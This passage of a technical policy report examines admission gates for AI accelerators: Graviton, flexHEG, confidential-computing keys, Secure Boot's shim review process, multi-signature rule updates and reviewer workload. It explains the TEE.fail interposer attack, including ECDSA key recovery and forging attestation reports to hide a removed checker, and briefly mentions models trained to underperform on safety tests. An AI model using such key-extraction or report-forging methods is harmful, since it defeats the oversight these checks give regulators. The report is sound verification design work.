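The driver could instead give the gate only some of the 44 keys. Each copy engine uses different keys for each direction, so the customer could withhold the ones that protect results. But all the channels on an engine share its keys, so a gate that could decrypt a kernel could also decrypt any weights or prompts that the same program sent through that engine. Nvidia could reserve one engine for code, but the GPU would then have to reject code that arrived through the others.

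This option is the easiest to understand but the worst for confidentiality. A key that decrypts these messages can also create them, so a compromised gate could alter a customer's work as well as read it.

#### Running the check in the customer's TEE

A checker inside the confidential virtual machine could read kernels before the driver encrypts them. Honeycomb puts one of its monitors there. The workload would stay in the TEE, and the inspector would receive only an attestation report showing that the approved checker was running.

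For this to work as a gate, the GPU would have to require that report before accepting work, which would reverse the current arrangement. Some of the necessary tools exist. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs together. An IETF draft defines a single signed result for a TDX virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both only help someone decide whether to trust a machine, for instance before releasing secrets to it.

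#### Graviton: checking commands inside the GPU

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed a GPU that protects a customer's work even if the host's driver is hostile. Most of the changes are in the command processor, which fetches commands and passes them to the compute and copy engines. The arithmetic cores and memory controller stay the same.

The customer's software, running in a TEE, first sends the GPU a public key. The GPU's command processor generates a secret key for that customer's command queue and returns it, encrypted with the public key, in a signed message. From then on, the command processor accepts only commands encrypted with the secret key. A counter exposes any command that the host drops, repeats or reorders.

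The driver still determines where data goes in GPU memory, but it can no longer edit the page tables. It must send requests to the command processor, which records the owner of every 4 KB page, blocks requests to give one customer's page to another, and erases pages before reuse. The records take eight bytes per page, or 12 MB for a GPU with 6 GB of memory. An 80 GB H100 would need about 160 MB.

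Graviton can also compute a digest of any range of a customer's memory, which the customer can use to confirm that a kernel arrived intact. Graviton itself does not restrict what a kernel may compute, but an admission gate could build on the digest function. Before a kernel's first launch, the command processor would hash the code and check the hash against a list signed by the approval authority. It would then have to make the code read-only, because Graviton protects a customer's memory from other people but not from the customer's own kernels.

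Volos and colleagues emulated Graviton on an Nvidia Titan Black. Each protected launch took an extra 9.2 microseconds, including 3 microseconds for decryption in the emulator. They estimated that dedicated hardware would decrypt a command in about 30 nanoseconds. On that assumption, Graviton slowed three test programs by 17% to 33%, mostly because of encryption. They left kernels that launch other kernels to future work, and a gate would need to cover those launches too.

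Nvidia might be able to add an allowlist through firmware, because its current GPUs have some of the necessary parts. A security processor called SEC2 verifies signed commands for certain driver tasks before running them, and the CUDA libraries also fetch keys for it. But a valid signature currently shows only that a command came from the customer's virtual machine.

The customer would reveal nothing new, since Nvidia's chip has to decrypt the workload anyway to run it. But the authority would depend on Nvidia's closed firmware. Wang and Oswald note that the security of trusted execution environments (TEEs) in general depends on trusting the manufacturer and is difficult to prove rigorously.

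#### Sending the gate hashes instead of code

The GPU could hash each kernel after decrypting it, sign the hash and send it to a separate gate. The kernel would run only if the gate returned a signed approval. The gate would never hold a decryption key, and its maker could be independent of Nvidia. But if the customer's software computed the hash, it could send the hash of an approved kernel and run a different one.

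Kernel hashes can reveal details of the model a GPU is running. An inspector could hash every kernel in the public releases of cuBLAS and compare the results with the hashes from the GPU. A match would identify the library version and the operation. The order of the kernels and their matrix sizes could then reveal much of the model's structure. The GPU would disclose far less if it reported only that every kernel was on the approved list, but the gate would have to rely on the GPU to do the comparison correctly.

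### Nvidia's objection to back doors

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely. Some American policymakers wanted such controls, while China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer.

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber accepts optional monitoring software that users know about and agree to.

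A gate that holds session keys is much like the Clipper Chip, because anyone who broke into it could read the traffic it protects. The comparison fits a public allowlist inside the GPU less well, since that gate would not store copies of customers' keys for anyone else. Like Nvidia's mining limiter, however, the allowlist would be a public control that users could not switch off, and a stolen approval key or a faulty update could affect every GPU.

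Petrie and colleagues think local checking can protect trade secrets. In flexHEG, the guarantee processor would read all of the accelerator's traffic but release only a general claim, such as that a training run stayed under a limit on operations. They write that this would not reveal the exact number of operations "or other technical details". Because the processor's design would be public, users could confirm what it releases.

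A series of such claims could reveal a lot, even though one alone reveals very little. Suppose a developer has used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and an inspector may ask whether the total is below any chosen limit. A "yes" for 10²⁶ and a "no" for 10²⁵ put the total within a factor of ten. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten more would narrow it to about a thousandth of its width. To prevent this, the rules would need to fix the limits in advance and restrict the number of questions.

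Some checks would also require disclosing more than a count of operations. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it would be very difficult to verify, while preserving privacy, that nobody had trained a model to underperform on safety tests. Because flexHEG's firmware can be updated, users' privacy would also depend on who could sign an update, since a later version could release more information than the version users had examined.

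FlexHEG would also have to work with Nvidia's confidential computing mode. If the guarantee processor were outside the GPU, it would need the session keys to read the host's commands. Its tamper-resistant enclosure and public design would make it safer to hold those keys there than in an ordinary gate, but the customer would still have to trust it with all the data they protect.

### Physical attacks on TEEs in 2025

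All these protections assume that attackers cannot read secrets out of a TEE. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that read such secrets using an interposer, a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory, according to Intel (2025). The third, TEE.fail, followed within weeks (The Hacker News, 2025) and worked on current servers with DDR5 memory.

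*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that hobbyists could build from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack exploits the deterministic memory encryption in server TEEs, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. This lets an attacker recognise when a value recurs at an address, although the interposer cannot decrypt the memory.

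That is enough to recover a signing key. To sign a message, the processor chooses a secret random number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up each piece in a table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records each entry's ciphertext as the processor fills the table, then sees which entries it reads back. This reveals *k* piece by piece. In ECDSA, a widely used signature method, the two parts of a signature, *r* and *s*, satisfy

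s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod n

where *h* is the message's hash, *d* is the secret key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve for the key:

d = r⁻¹(s × k − h) mod n

Chuang and colleagues used this approach to extract an Intel attestation key from a fully updated server after observing a single signing operation. The key let them sign reports for virtual machines that had no TEE protection. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors, even with a feature enabled that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

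Researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer along with a forged report for their own virtual machine. Software that relied on the two reports accepted them, although the workload was running without any TEE protection. The researchers did this without breaking Nvidia's GPU.

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. They suggest that customers verify a server's location or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that ordinary attestation identifies the code but not where it is running.

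Those remedies help a customer who trusts the data centre, but do little for a regulator whose adversary owns the "secure building". The owner could attach an interposer to one server, extract its key, and use it to forge reports for other servers until someone detected the forgery and revoked the key. These reports would show the approved checker in the customer's TEE even if the owner had removed it.

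Tying each report to a particular GPU would not solve this. The owner could supply a genuine report from every GPU while running the virtual machines without protection. A flexHEG enclosure around the accelerator would not help either, because the interposer goes on the host's memory, outside the enclosure. The authority would need inspectors on site or an enclosure around the whole server.

A check inside the GPU avoids this attack. Data-centre GPUs keep their main memory inside the chip's package, where the connections are much harder to reach than those of a removable memory module. Volos and colleagues chose to trust GPU memory for that reason. Gu and colleagues warn that opening a modern GPU package to probe it has a high chance of destroying the chip, although an owner with a large stock could accept losing a few.

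## UEFI Secure Boot as a model for approving kernels and firmware

An admission gate needs an organisation that decides what to sign. The PC industry has run a process for deciding this for more than a decade. Most PCs start with firmware that follows the UEFI standard. The standard's Secure Boot feature allows a boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) to run only if it has an accepted signature.

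Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes the two lists that Secure Boot uses. The DB lists the certificates and software that the firmware accepts, and the DBX lists what it must refuse. Anyone who holds a key called the KEK can change both lists. Almost every PC accepts Microsoft's certificates, so Linux distributors generally need Microsoft's signature. A PC's owner can usually install other keys or switch Secure Boot off, and a gate meant to restrict an accelerator's owner would have to prevent both.

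### How a Linux distributor gets its boot loader signed

Microsoft signs shim, a small program that contains the Linux distributor's own certificate, instead of signing each Linux release. The firmware checks shim, which then checks the main boot loader (usually GRUB), and the distributor can sign later updates itself. In a comment on *A report from the 2022 Image-Based Linux Summit*, the developer mjg59 (2022) explains that distributors don't want to wait a month to release a new Linux kernel.

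Getting shim signed takes five steps:

1. The distributor builds shim from the official source code and publishes the result on GitHub, with build instructions and answers to a questionnaire.
2. Reviewers confirm the identity of a new distributor's contacts. According to shim-review's *reviewer guidelines*, they usually send each contact an encrypted list of random words to copy back.
3. A reviewer rebuilds shim and compares the hashes. shim-review's *submitting* warns that nobody will sign a binary that reviewers cannot reproduce.
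4. The reviewers examine any changes to the code, how the distributor protects its signing key, and how it will block its own older versions. They also consider whether the distributor is likely to be around to fix future flaws.
5. Once the reviewers mark the submission "accepted", the distributor sends it to Microsoft. Microsoft reviews it manually and may still refuse, according to its *UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021).

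The reviewers include developers from the distributions, and the wait varies widely. On 29 October 2025, iPXE, a program that starts computers over a network, still needed two reviews. Stappers (2025) reports in *iPXE 16.1 shim (new submission)* that it was accepted a day later. maxamillion complained in *Please resolve the seemingly stalled secure boot shim issue* of little progress or explanation for CentOS Stream 10.

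Approvals can speed up before a deadline. Steve McIntyre (2026), in *It's dead, Jim!*, counts 21 accepted reviews in the five weeks before an important certificate expired in June 2026. Microsoft signed some of those submissions in less than a day, so finding reviewers seems to limit approvals more than signing does.

### Signed loaders that turned out to be unsafe

BlackLotus, malware that researchers analysed in 2023, got past Secure Boot by exploiting a flaw in a genuine Windows boot loader. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old loader still had a valid signature, so BlackLotus could install it on fully updated PCs. Microsoft began revoking the old loader in stages, because revoking it immediately would have stopped many recovery disks and installation drives from starting.

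In January 2025, Microsoft revoked a signed program found in several companies' recovery software. The program loaded another file without checking its signature, so an attacker could substitute any code. That September, Microsoft announced that companies submitting such programs would need a yearly audit by an approved outside firm. *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) explains that shim review satisfies this requirement, except for proprietary code that the reviewers cannot cover.

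Old approvals caused another security problem in 2026. The security company ESET found 11 old versions of shim that could start untrusted code on any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate. It reported them in February, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, several vendors had made their own versions of shim and not applied later fixes. Nobody had revoked the old files. The number still in circulation is unknown because the public record of submissions goes back only to 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*.

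Storage also limits revocation. Each revoked file takes 48 bytes in the DBX (32 for its hash and 16 to identify who added it), and a PC typically has about 32 KB for the DBX, enough for fewer than 700 files. In 2020, a flaw in GRUB called BootHole affected so many signed files that the revocations used about 10 KB, almost a third of the space.

SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting), introduced in shim 15.3, saves space by giving each component a generation number. If generation 3 of GRUB fixes a flaw, one short rule can block every build from generations 1 and 2, whichever distributor made it. But older versions of shim don't support SBAT, so Microsoft still had to revoke the 11 shims through the DBX.

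### Test keys and expired certificates

A signing process also fails if products trust the wrong key. In its 2024 PKfail disclosure, Binarly reported that hundreds of PC models had shipped with test versions of the platform key, which controls the KEK. The test certificates were labelled "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP", and the private key for one had leaked online, so anyone who had it could approve their own boot software on the affected PCs. An accelerator's factory test should therefore confirm that the chip contains the approval authority's production key, and attestation reports should identify that key.

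Signing keys eventually need replacing, even if they are secure. Microsoft's 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026, and Notebookcheck gives 19 October as the expiry date for the one that signs Windows. McIntyre notes that replacement usually begins halfway through a certificate's life, which would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 but did not start signing other companies' boot software with them until October 2025.

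Because of the delay, distributors had to support some new PCs that trust only the new certificates and many old ones that have only the 2011 versions. Microsoft returned two signed copies of each submission, and Steve McIntyre combined the signatures into one file for Debian that should start on most machines.

The expiry of the old certificates did not stop PCs from starting, because Secure Boot is not supposed to enforce expiry dates. However, Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains that machines without the new certificates no longer receive boot-level fixes. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that administrators also had problems with the certificate replacement, including PCs that repeatedly prompted for disk recovery keys.

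A gate that enforced expiry dates would withdraw old approvals automatically, but a late renewal could stop an entire data centre. The authority should therefore install each new key years before the old one expires and accept signatures from both during the changeover.

### An approval process for accelerators

The authority could adapt the shim process to libraries and firmware as follows:

1. The developer submits the source code, the compiled files, the target GPU types and a description of what each kernel's arguments mean. Firmware submissions also explain which hardware settings the code can change.
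2. The authority repeats the build and compares the hashes. Developers who tune their kernels submit the chosen settings.
3. Automated tools check the machine code for memory safety, as Honeycomb does, and for bounded loops. They also list every change since the last approved version.
4. Two reviewers from different organisations examine what the tools cannot decide, including how the new kernels might combine with approved ones.
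5. The authority signs a manifest of hashes, permitted devices, version numbers and an expiry date.
6. A public log records the manifest before any gate may accept it.
7. Operators install the new manifest on a few machines first, then on the rest. Gates without an internet connection can receive it on a storage device.
8. The authority revokes a file by leaving its hash out of the next manifest. Gates reject manifests that have expired or have a lower version number than the current one.
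9. For an urgent repair, two reviewers check only the changes and issue an approval that lasts 14 days. A full review follows.

The manifest avoids the DBX's storage problem because it doesn't have to list revoked kernels. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 10,000 kernels take 320 KB. But an operator who misses an update loses access to good kernels as well as bad ones.

The log makes secret approvals much harder. It arranges hashes in a tree where each higher hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers every entry, so changing or removing an old entry changes the top hash. To prove that a manifest is in a log of a million entries, the authority needs to send the gate only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

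A dishonest log operator could still show the gate one history and the public another. Independent witnesses could prevent this by checking that each new version of the log only adds entries to the last one, then signing its top hash. The gate would require signatures from several witnesses. Secure Boot has no equivalent record of everything Microsoft has approved. Such a record would have made the old shims easier to find.

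Emergency repairs need their own procedure because security researchers may not keep a flaw secret for long. In a discussion of new shim and GRUB flaws (Openwall, 2026), the person reporting them offered to wait longer so that distributors could coordinate revocation. A reply quoted the mailing list's policy that secrecy of less than seven days is "preferable". An ordinary review could easily take longer than that.

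Shim lets distributors sign their own updates, which is its most useful feature and the hardest to copy. This works because distributors want their users' PCs to be secure, but an AI company that could sign its own kernels could approve the ones the gate was supposed to block. The authority could let a chipmaker sign routine library updates, but not the company whose workloads it restricts.

### Requiring several signatures

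A single authority could make a mistake, abuse its position or lose its key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a flexHEG device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties sign it. The device hashes the update, ignores unknown signers and repeat signatures, and counts the valid signatures that remain.

Suppose five countries, A to E, each hold one key and an update needs three signatures. The accelerators run version 7 of the rules, which caps training at 10²⁶ operations. A and B sign version 8, which raises the cap to 10²⁷. An owner submits version 8 with two signatures from A and one from B. The device counts only two signers and keeps version 7. Any three countries can therefore block an update by refusing to sign.

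Next, A, B and C sign version 9, which lowers the cap to 5 × 10²⁵. An owner in E can decline to install it. To force the change, Petrie and Aarne would use periodic licences, which CNAS also proposed, and set a minimum version in each licence. If licences last 30 days, an accelerator that renewed just before the change could use the old rules for almost another month. It would then stop until the owner installed version 9.

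Countries could also use this power for coercion. If licences also need three signatures, any three countries can shut down every accelerator by refusing to renew them. With a four-of-five rule, two could. Renewing a licence under existing rules should therefore need fewer signatures than changing the rules. Three countries could also use an ordinary update to remove the other two from the list of signers, so changes to that list should need four or five signatures.

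Petrie and Aarne also propose a fallback ruleset that slows the accelerator but that nobody can revoke. This would limit the damage a hostile majority could do. However, if the fallback had a security flaw, the parties could not fix it without the owner's cooperation.

Requiring multiple signatures also protects against the kind of key theft Nvidia suffered in 2022. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief obtains at least three of five is about 0.12%. The advantage shrinks if all five countries keep their keys in the same type of device, because one flaw could expose them all.

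### Workload and delay

The number of reviewers needed depends on how often the software changes. The estimates below use rough release rates based on 2025. That year, Nvidia updated several branches of its data-centre driver every month or two and released about eight versions of the CUDA toolkit, while vLLM aimed for a release every two weeks. The review times are assumptions, and they include only enough time for people to examine the changes that automated tools flag.

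| Software | Releases per year | Person-days per review | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre driver and firmware | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| CUDA toolkit and libraries | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| vLLM | 26 | 5 | 130 |
| Total | 54 | | 490 |

At 220 working days per year, reviewing each release once would take about 2.2 full-time people, and two independent reviews would take 4.5. Doing two reviews for ten similar collections of software would take about 45 people. A regulator could afford that, although few people understand GPU machine code.

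Experimental kernels would overwhelm the same staff. If 50 engineers at one company each tried 20 versions per day and each review took an hour, the authority would need 125 reviewers for that company alone. Those kernels would need the automatic signing compiler described earlier.

For production software, the main drawback is delay. If approval takes three weeks and vLLM releases a new version every two weeks, its users would always run a version that is three to five weeks old. Without the review, they could run one that is at most two weeks old. Support for a new model could arrive three weeks late, which might matter to a company competing to offer that model first. With a one-week review, the approved version would be one to three weeks old.

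### Outside laboratories

The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) is another way to find reviewers. A device manufacturer hires an approved security company to examine its firmware and source code. The reviewer then publishes a short signed report that gives the firmware's hash and any serious flaws that remain. Data-centre operators can compare that hash with the one their device reports.

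S.A.F.E. spreads reviews over several laboratories and keeps the source code private. But it does not block anything, since each operator decides what to do about a bad report. The laboratories also look for security flaws, not for code that lets an owner exceed a training limit. An approval authority could use their reports in its human review and still make the final decision itself. Because the manufacturer pays for the review, the authority should choose the laboratory, or at least assign a second one at random.

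### Secrecy, liability and capture

AI companies may refuse to submit their fastest kernels because the source code could help a competitor. Shim reviewers mostly avoid this problem because most of the code they review is open source. For proprietary kernels, accredited laboratories could review the code under confidentiality agreements and rebuild the files on isolated machines. The public log could record a hash of the kernel combined with a secret random number, so that outsiders could not test guesses about the kernel's contents. A few reviewers would still see the code and might later work for a competitor.

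The authority might be partly liable if a kernel it approved let a company exceed a legal limit. Suddenly revoking that approval, however, could stop a hospital's or bank's service. Reviewers who risk punishment only for approving too much will tend to refuse or delay. The law could protect reviewers who followed published procedures and require them to decide, with reasons, by a fixed date. Developers would remain liable for false statements in their submissions. These rules would not compensate a customer whose service stopped, so the authority or the chipmaker would also need insurance.

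Secure Boot has already raised concern about capture, in which an approver serves its own interests or those of the companies it oversees. Steve McIntyre acknowledges that Microsoft's role as gatekeeper for Linux is very unpopular with some people. Microsoft also refuses to sign code under GPLv3, a licence that GRUB uses, because the licence might let someone demand the signing keys, which is a legal concern as well as a security one.

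Shim reviewers must come from outside the project they review, though one participant in the iPXE discussion, quoted by Stappers, asked for a clearer definition of who counts as unrelated. For accelerators, requiring several signatures would prevent one captured party from approving or blocking an update alone. Published decisions and an appeals process would help developers challenge unfair refusals. But these measures work less well if all the signers depend on the same chipmaker for expertise. Because there are few independent specialists, the authority might have to train its own and pay them enough that they don't leave for the companies they review.
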